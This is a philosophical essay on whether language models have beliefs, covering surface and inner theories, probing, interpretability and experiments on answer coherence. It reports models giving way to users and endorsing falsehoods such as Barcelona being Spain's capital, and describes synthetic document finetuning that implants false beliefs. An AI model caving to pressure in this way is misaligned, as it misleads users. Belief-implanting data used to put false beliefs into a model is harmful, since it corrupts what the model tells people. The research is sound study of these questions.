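Schwitzgebel's main reply to the argument from explanation is that nobody yet knows the right explanation. He compares theories of how belief works inside the mind to theories of the planets between Copernicus and Newton. Astronomers knew roughly where Mars would appear the following August. To explain why, some said that it rode on a crystalline sphere, others that the Sun moved it by magnetism, and Descartes that a vortex carried it round. Someone who refused to choose could say only that its path in August fitted the pattern of its earlier movements. That explanation was less substantial than the others, but it was true.

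He is glad that Descartes and others proposed mechanisms, but he objects to defining a planet as a body that rides in a vortex before anyone knows whether vortices exist. He thinks the idea that we store and retrieve sentences oversimplifies how we come to believe something like "my children's happiness is more important than their success in school". But he accepts that people have representations in the early stages of vision, because evidence from behaviour, experience and biology all supports this.

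Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could answer that the card-sorting and inference experiments have already moved us beyond speculation about inner states. They have a point about reasoning that takes a few seconds, but there is much less evidence of this kind about a man's lifelong attitude to women.

The comparison also makes Schwitzgebel's case sound more provisional than it is. If he is right that the alien has beliefs, nothing we learn about human brains could show that it doesn't. Yet he says it is better to stay at the surface until we have the right account of the architecture and know that we have it, which suggests that finding this account could show that belief was a hidden state after all.

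### What people have and what belief requires

Psychologists may one day find out whether human beliefs have separate vehicles, but that would not settle whether the inner isomorphism constraint is true. The constraint covers every possible believer, and all the experiments had human participants. Even if the experiments had proved that every person stores a sentence for each core belief, the alien and the network twin might still believe things in some other way. Schwitzgebel allows that people may have an internal representation of P whenever they believe that P. He compares this to discovering a switch set to "E" in the brain of every extravert. The switch would explain why people are extraverted, but it would not be what extraversion is.

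To get from human psychology to belief in general, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely on the principle that we should accept the account of a thing's nature given by our most successful scientific explanations. If belief is like water in this respect, the alien may have only something that resembles belief.

It is hard to decide which explanations matter. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that psychological laws determine what it is to stand in the belief relation to a representation, and they include among these laws the discomfort that contrary evidence causes. An alien might feel no such discomfort and calmly change its mind whenever the evidence went against it. If that law is essential to belief, the alien has no beliefs, because it is more reasonable than we are. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could rely only on more general laws, such as those of inference, but a creature built very differently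 from us might obey those too. Schwitzgebel similarly says that ruling out beliefs in artificial systems just because they are built differently would cut the inquiry short.

The man at the meeting raises the same issue for surface supervenience. Suppose he has stored both P and not-P, while a counterpart with exactly the same dispositions has stored only P and is surprised by clever women because of a habit of association. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory, the first man believes women are less intelligent and the second does not, which would make surface supervenience false. In practice the two would probably differ on the surface too, since a good argument might change a stored belief more easily than a habit. But if they didn't, the women who worked with them would have the same reasons to complain about both. It is hard to see what we would gain by saying that only one of them believed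 women were less intelligent, unless we were interested in the mechanism for its own sake.

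## A language model judged by what it says and does

The women who work with the man at the meeting have to judge him by his words and conduct, because they can't see what his mind has stored. People who use a language model are in much the same position. A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, and systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are further trained to answer people. If belief depends only on surface-level facts, these users are observing the right kind of facts, though they may not observe all of them.

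Surface supervenience alone doesn't settle whether a model has beliefs. It implies that two models with the same surface-level facts have the same beliefs, which would be true even if neither had any. Nor can we use it to infer that a model has beliefs because a person does. Suppose Sally had a language and a model gave every answer she would give. Her experiences are surface-level facts too, so a model without experiences still wouldn't be her surface-level duplicate. To decide whether the model has beliefs, we need a theory of which surface-level facts add up to a belief.

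### Behaviour alone, or behaviour and experience

If only behaviour counts, a model has a belief when it has the dispositions characteristic of someone with that belief. Schwitzgebel points out that behaviourists could disagree about which dispositions matter. A model that only produces text can have beliefs if dispositions to use language are enough, but not if belief requires dispositions to act bodily in the world we share.

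The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a simple question-answering system built on a language model does not, properly speaking, have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he allowed that it is natural to say loosely that ChatGPT "knows" you are a computer scientist, but noted that you can't ask a simple conversational system whether the pot is full of water. He then considered systems that take in images, retrieve web pages or run code. Many current systems do all three, so an objection based on lack of contact with the world applies to fewer systems than it did in 2022.

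Robots would make it harder to avoid talking about beliefs. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that fetches pills from a drawer. If someone secretly moves the pills, the robot goes to the drawer, says the pills are supposed to be there and starts searching for them. It would be natural to explain this by saying that the robot thought the pills were in the drawer.

If belief depends partly on conscious experience, we can't tell whether a language model has beliefs until we know whether it is conscious. On Schwitzgebel's theory, a system with no experiences is at best an in-between case of a believer, because it lacks the feelings of surprise, confidence and doubt that are part of the pattern that makes up belief. Pautz's theory implies that an unconscious model believes nothing. Without the requirement of consciousness, a model that reliably writes "Paris is the capital of France" might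 seem to have a belief in one of the two ways Pautz describes, by accepting a sentence of a public language.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes belief to require less. It argues that our everyday practice of ascribing mental states gives us a defeasible reason to ascribe knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, but that we should be more cautious about ascribing consciousness to them. Pautz would deny that belief can be separated so easily from consciousness.

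According to Schwitzgebel, most scientists and most of the public think no artificial system is meaningfully conscious yet. He expects this agreement to break down soon and doubts that science will restore it, because every test relies on assumptions about consciousness that some experts reasonably reject. Meanwhile, people will want to tell each other how models are likely to respond.

### Five conditions for belief*

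Schwitzgebel introduces the term "belief*". A system, conscious or not, has a belief* if it has the right behavioural dispositions, along with cognitive dispositions that we can define through behaviour. He gives five rough conditions for a language model to have a belief*, and one of his examples is the belief* that cobalt is two elements to the right of manganese in the periodic table.

| Condition | What it requires for the fact about cobalt |
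|---|---|
| **Direct answers.** The model consistently states the fact when someone asks about it. | It answers "cobalt" when a user asks what is two to the right of manganese. |
| **Use.** It frequently states the fact when this is relevant to something else it is writing. | When a user asks whether manganese and cobalt are neighbours, it explains that cobalt is two places along. |
| **No denials.** It rarely denies the fact, claims not to know it or denies what plainly follows from it. | It doesn't answer "iron" or "I don't know", or say that cobalt is to the left of manganese. |
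| **Inference.** When the fact and its other beliefs* plainly imply something that matters to what it is about to write, it commonly draws that conclusion or enters a state that helps it to do so later. | It concludes that a cobalt atom has two more protons than a manganese atom if it needs this for a calculation. |
| **Stability.** These dispositions last unless new evidence counts against the fact. | It still says "cobalt" after a user replies "I don't think so". |

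In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet what was two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered "iron" and said that iron was number 27, then listed cobalt as number 27 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. On other occasions it simply got the answer right or wrong. Schwitzgebel judged that the models of the time did not generally meet his conditions, though they were very stable about common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. He deliberately left the conditions vague because he thinks that ascribing a belief* only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand.

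### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

More recent models give more coherent answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reasoned that if a model has a degree of belief about something, that one number should predict its answers to many different questions. The model had to consider whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They used 500 cases of each kind. For each case, they asked the model for three estimates of how likely the event was and thirteen decisions, such as whether to test the patient.

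Twelve of the decisions came with instructions, which took three forms. One told the model to act if the probability was above a threshold t. Another offered a bet that would gain r points if the event happened and lose one point if it didn't. The third said that missing the event was r times as bad as a false alarm. If the model's degree of belief is p, the bet is worth taking when

pr − (1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1/(r + 1).

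Weighing the two errors gives the same result, so the three forms of instruction are equivalent when the threshold t is 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of about 33, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. A model that assigns a probability of 25 per cent should therefore act at the three lower thresholds but not at 33 per cent, whichever form the instructions take.

They did not assume that a model's stated probability was its degree of belief. Instead, they inferred a number z between 0 and 1 from some of its outputs in each case and used z to predict the others. For each decision they assumed that

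log [Pr(act) / Pr(not act)] = α + β log [z / (1 − z)], with β > 0,

so that a higher degree of belief always makes the model more likely to act. They estimated α and β from other cases. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the outputs correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. For the most capable models, they stayed accurate for a form of instruction, or a whole subject, that the researchers had left out when estimating the numbers. A single request for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance in the best models.

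Less capable models were less predictable, and they often needed a higher probability to act on a bet than on other decisions. The strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, showed little of this difference.

These results are good evidence that a capable model's answers don't depend only on how someone words the question. But a simple risk calculator would be even more coherent. It could compute a patient's risk from a formula and compare it with any threshold you gave it, yet few people would say it believed the patient was ill. The model differs from it mainly in breadth, since the model also handles Werewolf and social science. Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, and they accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

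### Holding out under pressure

A model might give coherent answers to separate questions and still change those answers too easily in a long argument. Schwitzgebel qualifies his remark about Paris by citing Marianna Ganapini, Anna Sokol and Nitesh Chawla's *Do LLMs Have Beliefs?* (2026). *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) describes a test of how firmly models hold to five claims: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that people landed on the Moon and that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

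In each conversation, the user disputes one of the claims for twenty turns without offering evidence against it. In some turns the user appeals to friendship and trust. In others the user asks how a model can know what it can't check, or exploits what the model has already conceded. The researchers ran each conversation five times. They recorded a model as giving way at a turn if, in at least one run, it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgement. They use "endorse" to mean only that the output presents the claim as true.

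All eight models from October 2025 gave in, typically within three to eight turns. Some accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user said that friends have to trust each other. The researchers then tested eight successors from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some of these resisted appeals to friendship, even when the user threatened to end the conversation, but they too eventually gave in to philosophical arguments. A model typically conceded that its confidence was only a statistical weight, then applied this to particular facts, and finally withdrew the claim.

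Strictly, giving way like this violates the stability condition, because the user offered no evidence against the claims. But Schwitzgebel requires only relative stability. Five runs of twenty turns produce a hundred replies, and a model counts as giving way whether it did so in one of them or in most. The researchers also didn't test people, and a person put through the same conversation might well agree that the Earth is flat just to end it. Sokol and colleagues excluded replies that openly played along, but acknowledge that a model might play along without showing it.

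A model that ends up agreeing with a false claim may have an excuse, like Joe, who kept quiet about his beer only while the gunman was there. These models firmly rejected the false claims at the start of each conversation, and would presumably do so again in a new one. This suggests that a model keeps its belief* that the Earth is round, even if it says the Earth is flat by the end of one conversation. But if the believer is the particular instance the user talks to in that conversation, it may have lost the belief*.

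### New names

Even perfectly consistent answers might show only that a model passes on what people have written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use the name "bibliotechnism" for the view that a model transmits information as a library or a photocopier does, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own.

Lederman and Mahowald begin by defending the view that the text a language model produces borrows its meaning from human writing. A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is about Shakespeare because of its causal connection to what an author wrote, even if the page flew into the machine by accident. Language models also write sentences that nobody has written before, but the words come from the training text, and models combine them intelligibly because that text is intelligible. They conclude that even new sentences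 can have borrowed meaning.

Names that a model invents are harder to explain. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent a name for them and give only true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and died on the scaffold in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but the model can't have copied this use from its training text. In another example, a model makes a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and uses the names to describe it. Nobody can have named those parts before, because they didn't exist.

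If these names refer and the model has no intentions, the reference must come from human intentions somewhere else. Lederman and Mahowald consider four sources and find problems with all of them:

- **People who gave feedback in training.** A model without such feedback could probably also do the task well enough for its names to refer.
- **The model's makers.** One team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything.
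- **The user.** A random process could produce the same request with no user behind it, and the new name would still seem to refer.
- **The reader.** If frogs evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, a listener could learn about the weather from them, but the croak still wouldn't be a word.

On a standard theory, a person who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. If models have intentions, this theory also explains the names they introduce.

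Interpretationism would allow models to have intentions. On Lederman and Mahowald's version, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The hypothesis must make accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and the predictions must be easy to derive. For example, if you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, you can predict that it will say Lu teaches students and reads French. Nobody could easily work this out from the model's weights. The hypothesis can even help you predict what a model will say when it makes things up, since a model that wrongly says Lu teaches at Harvard will probably put Lu's office in Cambridge. But a model that was radically inconsistent about everything would have no beliefs.

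The argument from names is weaker than the argument from interpretationism. Suppose a program replaces "Robespierre" with an invented name throughout an encyclopedia article. The program has no intentions, but the new name plausibly refers to Robespierre because it stands where his name stood. A language model might do something similar in a more complicated way. This explanation works less well for the picture, whose parts had no earlier names to replace. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the view that the new names don't refer, and they claim only that such names are some evidence that models have attitudes.

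Their interpretationism also seems to imply that Blockhead has beliefs. They deny beliefs to ELIZA, an early program that could pass for a conversational partner, because we can predict its behaviour better by treating it as a look-up table than by attributing beliefs to it. But Blockhead's table is too big to search, and attributing beliefs to it would nearly always let us predict its next reply. Anyone who agrees with Block about his machine would therefore need to add something to this account.

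### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a stronger conclusion without relying on interpretationism. Their Whole Hog Thesis is that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans, which knows things, wants things and makes plans. They set consciousness aside, partly because they think it is too hard to discuss alongside everything else. Their argument starts from the observation that if you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you the answer. They then connect this to other mental features:

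- Anything that reliably gives correct answers about a topic knows things about it, and therefore believes them.
- Answering a question is an action, and anything that acts has intentions and therefore goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

Cappelen and Dever say only that each step is reasonable unless there is strong evidence against it. They don't insist that these connections hold by the nature of belief or action.

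They also accuse sceptics of two fallacies. The first is to argue that because a model is an autocomplete system, it is nothing more. A van Gogh is pigment in oil, but it is also a great painting. The second is to treat mistakes as evidence that a model has no mind. Children make things up and wander off in the middle of conversations, but nobody doubts they have minds. This is a fair point about minds, but it doesn't show that a model has any particular belief. On Schwitzgebel's view, a model that gives inconsistent answers about cobalt lacks part of what it takes to have a belief about it.

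The argument depends most on its starting observation. Sceptics will say that ChatGPT only seems to understand the question, and Cappelen and Dever spend several chapters defending the observation as legitimate evidence. But you would observe the same thing if you talked to Blockhead. It would tell you that Paris is the capital of France and thank you for correcting its mistakes, so by the same argument it would have knowledge and goals too. Cappelen and Dever could answer that finding Blockhead's lookup table is strong evidence that it doesn't. But they also hold that the answers to their questions about ChatGPT don't depend on the details of how it works inside. If finding a table would change our verdict about Blockhead, it is hard to see why nothing we might find inside ChatGPT could change our verdict about ChatGPT.

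### What a model wants

Cappelen and Dever's argument establishes only modest goals. A model that answers your question may have the goal of answering it, but that isn't the same as preferring waffles to eggs. When Schwitzgebel asked ChatGPT 4.5 in 2025 which was better, it sometimes chose waffles, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes expressed no preference until he pressed it. A person who answered this way would have no settled preference.

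Stable answers wouldn't be enough for a desire if the model never acted on them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), by Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, treats beliefs and desires as requiring robust dispositions to act, a condition separate from having inner representations of the world.

It is hard to infer an agent's desires from its choices, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. Smolin and Wilder gave the model decisions to make and, in most of them, told it how much each outcome mattered. This made the model's degree of belief easier to infer, but it also means that those decisions show how well the model follows instructions about what to value and reveal little about any desires of its own.

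In one of the thirteen decisions, however, the model had no such instructions. In these medical cases, it had to say whether to test the patient, and decide for itself how bad each possible error would be. If it recommended a test whenever its degree of belief was above 10 per cent, it would be treating a missed case as nine times as bad as an unnecessary test, by the same formula as before. Stronger models came closer to acting on a fixed threshold, which is something like having a stable preference, although it may only reflect what the model has learned about good medical practice. Smolin and Wilder didn't ask the models how they would weigh the errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model's stated preferences guide its choices.

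Sokol and colleagues' conversations offer a little more evidence. Some of the newer models kept to the facts when the user threatened to leave, as they would if they cared more about accuracy than about continuing the conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported working to make their models less ready to agree with users, which may explain this behaviour. The preference could still be real, because a model could acquire one through training.

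### Which entity has the beliefs

To test an agent's dispositions, we first have to decide what the agent is. Many people can talk to the same model at once, and their conversations may eventually contain incompatible claims.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Like "belief*", these terms leave open whether the beliefs and desires are genuine. In his view, a quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the thread of memory that makes up a conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports his comparison with an online shopping cart, which may run on machines in several parts of the world even though the shopper deals with a single cart throughout. The essay adds that virtual entities are as real as everyday objects.

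If Chalmers is right, the believer in the flat-Earth conversations is the thread. Once the user has persuaded it, the thread no longer has the steady dispositions that go with believing* that the Earth is round. The underlying model still has them, because it says that the Earth is round in most other conversations.

The choice is harder when a model plays a character. Suppose you ask a model to play a flat-Earther called Bert. The best way to predict Bert's next line is to ask what Bert believes. But if you say the game is over, the model will go back to saying that the Earth is round, so the belief* lasts only as long as the game. An actor who plays a murderer likewise doesn't acquire a murderer's desires. One objection is that the helpful assistant most users meet is also a character, which the model presents because of its training. A surface-level theorist can reply that the assistant's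 dispositions are much more robust than Bert's, since they persist across many conversations without anyone asking for them. If so, the difference between playing a part and believing is a matter of degree.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much threads of the same model differ. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times from scratch, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. A model's estimates generally predicted its decisions better when both followed the same reasoning, but estimates that followed different reasoning usually still helped predict the decisions.

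So threads share many beliefs*, presumably because the model learned them in training, but can diverge as each one reasons. For a fact like the capital of France, it rarely matters whether we ascribe the belief* to the model or to the thread. When a question takes some thought, the thread's own reasoning is a better guide to what it will do next. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to settle which entity has the beliefs, and we may not need to choose just one to predict behaviour.

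Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these interactions and leaves out phenomenology, the study of experience. This omission does little harm if only behaviour counts, but it would matter a great deal on Pautz's theory, because the believer has to be whatever is conscious. Even if we knew that something in the system was conscious, we couldn't tell from a thread's answers alone whether it was the thread, the model or the machine.

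## A language model judged by what is inside it

Users can see only a model's answers. Researchers who have the model's files can also record every number it computes while producing an answer, change any of these numbers and run the model again. Nobody can do this with a human brain. If the inner isomorphism constraint were true, we would need this kind of research to find out whether a model has beliefs.

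Suppose a model has stored the belief that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The constraint would require one inner state that carries that belief and no other, a separate state for the belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and so on. The model would also have to use each state in producing its output from its input. Finding information about cobalt somewhere in the model would therefore not be enough.

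### Where a belief could be

A language model turns each word of its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information from earlier words to later ones, and a small neural network then changes each list further. The model predicts the next word from the last word's list in the final layer. The activations exist only while the model is processing a text. Its weights, which determine how each layer changes the lists, normally stay fixed after training.

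In the version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* published in 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's lasting representations are in its weights and its momentary ones in its activations. Ramsey and colleagues' objections to looking for beliefs in either place also apply here, because activations don't last and many sentences share the same weights.

Goldstein and Levinstein use the distinction to answer an argument based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton. She holds that you believe something only if you can give it up in the face of strong evidence. What a model stores in its weights can't change in response to what a user says, so it seems not to count as belief. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model's activations do change, since models learn from examples and corrections within a conversation. They allow that if Helton is right, a model might have only momentary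 beliefs.

### How a probe works

Much of the search for beliefs uses probes. A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that researchers train to read a piece of information from its activations. To look for a state that marks statements as true or false, they do the following:

1. They collect statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and label each one true or false.
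2. They run each statement through the model and record the activation of its last word at a chosen layer, as a list of numbers x.
3. They train the probe on some of these lists. This means adjusting a list of weights w and a single number b until 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.
4. They test the probe on the remaining statements.

Here w·x is the weighted sum of the numbers in x, so the probe works like a single unit of a connectionist network. You can think of w as a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction each activation lies. The probe never receives the text, and the model doesn't change. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about.

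In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were accurate on their own set of statements, none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

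A later result may explain what went wrong. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Bürger and colleagues concluded that models track truth along two directions. One of them is general, while the other also depends on whether a statement is affirmative or negative. We can simplify this by giving each statement just two numbers:

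| Statement | General direction | Direction that depends on negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is the capital of France" (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Penguins can fly" (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| "Penguins cannot fly" (true) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "Paris is not the capital of France" (false) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on statements like the top two can classify them all correctly by using either number or their sum. If it has learned the number that depends on negation, it will get every negative statement wrong. If it has learned the sum, it can't classify negative statements at all.

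### Reading a fact and using it

Even an accurate probe may pick up information that the model ignores. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model received no rules and no picture of the board, but it learned to continue games with legal moves. It did equally well in games that began with an opening move left out of its training. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

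This doesn't yet show that the model represents the board. Its activations might contain only a record of the moves so far. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the board from that record.

To rule this out, researchers change the part of the activation that a probe relies on for a particular square, so that the probe would read white instead of black, and let the model finish its computation. If the model now gives high probability to moves that would be legal on the altered board, it must have been using that part of the activation to keep track of the square. Li and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's moves changed in this way, even for boards that could never occur in a real game.

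The same method works for grammar. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If changing its representation of "these" from plural to singular makes "apple" more likely, the model was using that representation.

Testing whether a model uses a belief is harder, because what a believer does also depends on what it wants. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help both someone who wants to tell the truth and someone who wants to deceive, though the two will say different things. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested a simple case. They subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and treated the result as the direction of truth. They then asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False" before and after shifting its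 activations along that direction.

If the shift systematically changes the model's verdicts, this is good evidence that the model uses the direction when asked what is true. It is weaker evidence of belief, because a belief that Paris is in France should also affect how the model plans a trip there.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an inner state should meet to count as belief-like. A state can meet each condition more or less fully. Their umbrella example is hypothetical.

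| Condition | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy.** The state is mostly right about things the model should know. | It marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false. | It marks common facts correctly only about half the time. |
| **Coherence.** The state is consistent, doesn't depend on wording and also covers combinations such as "A and B". | It gives the same value to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". | It marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. |
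| **Uniformity.** Researchers can read the state in the same way whatever the subject. | A probe trained on statements about cities also works for plants. | The direction that marks truths about numbers marks falsehoods about cities. |
| **Use.** The model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to decide what to write. | Researchers shift "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model recommends taking a newspaper into the rain. | They make the same shift, and the model still recommends the umbrella. |

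Accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe detects truth, because researchers can test it only on claims whose truth or falsity is settled. Among these claims, being true nearly always goes together with being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists, so the probe may have found one of those properties instead. Researchers can't separate these properties from truth by adding disputed claims, such as that humans have free will, because they wouldn't know which ones to label true.

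You can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probability that it is even and the probability that it is odd should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues used probes based on this kind of coherence to search for a model's beliefs without labels. But too many other states would also be coherent, such as one that tracked what was true in some imaginary world. Herrmann and Levinstein found that these probes also failed on sentences rephrased with negations.

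There is also some evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction of truth could differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity mainly because it would let researchers read a model's opinion on questions they can't answer themselves. This is a good reason to look for a uniform state, but it has little to do with what belief is. A model could track truth differently for every subject and still rely on what it had learned.

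They look inside models partly because the usual ways of measuring belief depend on rewards. Suppose you ask someone how likely it is to rain, and she answers with a probability x. You pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If her real degree of belief is p, she expects to receive

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²),

which is highest when x = p, so it pays her to be honest. A language model can't receive the money and may not want it. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models didn't plan far ahead and that their behaviour offered too little evidence. That is less true of current models, which carry out long tasks, and Smolin and Wilder got coherent answers from capable models by offering them bets for points.

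None of these conditions requires a separate state for each belief. A single direction of truth, shared by all the model's beliefs, would best meet the uniformity condition. In Fodor's terms, such a direction is more like the belief box than like a sentence inside it. It would show that the model takes a statement to be true, but the rest of the activation would have to supply the statement's content.

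The whole activation differs from one statement to the next, but these differences don't show that each belief has its own state, because an activation is too short-lived to be a belief that the model still holds when it isn't processing the statement.

### One state for each belief, or one for many

Othello-GPT comes closest to meeting the constraint. Researchers can change its representation of one square and leave the others alone, so it can be wrong about that square and right about the rest. But its world has only 64 squares. There is also some doubt about what its states represent. Friedman and Duede report that the probes give very different results depending on whether researchers label the pieces by colour or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is.

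Other small models seem to have states that carry many beliefs at once. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes work by Shai and colleagues, who trained models on sequences of symbols produced by a process with several hidden states. Someone who saw only the symbols could work out how likely each hidden state was. The researchers found that the models' activations represented these probabilities geometrically.

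Suppose there are three hidden states, A, B and C, and the activation represents their probabilities as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The same activation also represents the probability of "A or B" as 0.8 and the probability of "not A" as 0.5. Any change to the activation that makes A more likely must make B or C less likely. This is much like Lewis's map, on which no scrap showed only that Collingwood was east of Fitzroy. If a model's degrees of belief are like this, the model violates the constraint, even though its inner states represent the world rather well.

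The evidence about large models is more mixed. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached some of its answers. They replaced parts of the model with simpler substitutes, trained to produce the same outputs with far fewer active units, and followed which units affected which. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the researchers found that the model answers some questions in several steps by combining facts it has stored separately. For example, someone who had never learned the capital of the state that contains Dallas as a single fact would have to combine two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

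This looks like the case of Inspector Clouseau, where it made sense to ask which of his beliefs he had used. But the units in such a trace typically stand for things like a place or a planned rhyme, so many different beliefs would share them. The trace also describes the substitute parts, which may not work exactly as the originals do.

### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can also try to give a model a new belief and see what changes. In synthetic document finetuning, they have a language model write documents that treat a false claim as true. They then train the model they are studying on these documents as if they were more of its original training text.

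*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes an experiment in which models were finetuned on documents containing falsehoods about five subjects. One set of documents reported that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban, which in fact they rejected. Others gave false tips for baking cakes or made false claims about Roman concrete. The researchers generally used 40,000 documents of about 500 word-pieces each. To measure whether a model had accepted the falsehoods, they averaged three scores, including one from asking it to choose between a true and a false answer and one from a language model that judged which belief its replies fitted better.

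In one respect this is a better experiment than the one by Ramsey and colleagues, who trained their second network separately from the first. Finetuning adds information to an existing model, so the researchers could compare the same model before and after, and they found clear traces of the training in its activations. But such a trace needn't be a separate state for one belief. Twenty million word-pieces about baking contain many connected claims, and learning them typically changes weights throughout the model.

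*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested whether a model would still accept a claim if its training documents began with a warning that they were false. Some warnings were simple statements. Others were the more noticeable "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan", or several sentences explaining which parts were false. The warnings weakened the implanted beliefs only when the claims were egregiously false.

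The result recalls the Spinozan view that people automatically believe whatever they take in. But there may be a simpler explanation. Training rewards a model for predicting the whole document, including the false claims, and a warning at the top doesn't change that. A further test suggested that a model doesn't internalise a claim if it decides during training to pretend that the claim is true.

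It isn't obvious that these models believe what they have learned to say. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers can check whether they have implanted a belief only by the methods they would use for any other belief. The model might be playing a role, or might accept the claim only in some contexts. The measures of success in the cake experiment relied on the models' answers, so they can't remove this doubt.

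Editing a single fact would be a more direct test of the constraint. In 2022, Meng and colleagues located individual factual associations in a GPT model and edited them. If an edit changes one belief and leaves the rest unchanged, the model has a separate state for that belief, at least at an abstract level, even if the edit alters many weights. But the constraint requires such a state for every belief the model stores, and a few successful edits don't establish that.

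### Representations and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein require both inner representations and stable dispositions to act, and they find strong evidence that models have the representations. Drawing on several philosophical theories, they give five conditions that an inner state might have to meet:

- It carries information about the world, as probes can show.
- It helps to cause the system's behaviour, as interventions can show.
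- It takes part in reasoning that makes sense by everyday standards.
- Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents.
- It results from a process of selection, such as evolution.

For the condition about structure, they cite an experiment on GPT-3, which had learned from text alone. Patel and Pavlick showed it examples pairing the names of reddish colours with the numbers screens use to display them. It could then match names to numbers for blues too. This would be surprising unless the model's states for colour words were related to one another roughly as the colours are.

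Training selects weights that reduce a model's errors, much as evolution selects traits that help animals survive. Unlike mutations, changes to weights aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference affects what a state represents.

They also report failures. Some models learn that A is B but can't then output that B is A. There is evidence that Othello-GPT's moves come partly from a patchwork of narrow rules. Their case that models represent something about the world is still strong, but it doesn't show that models satisfy the constraint, because a single inner map could meet all five conditions.

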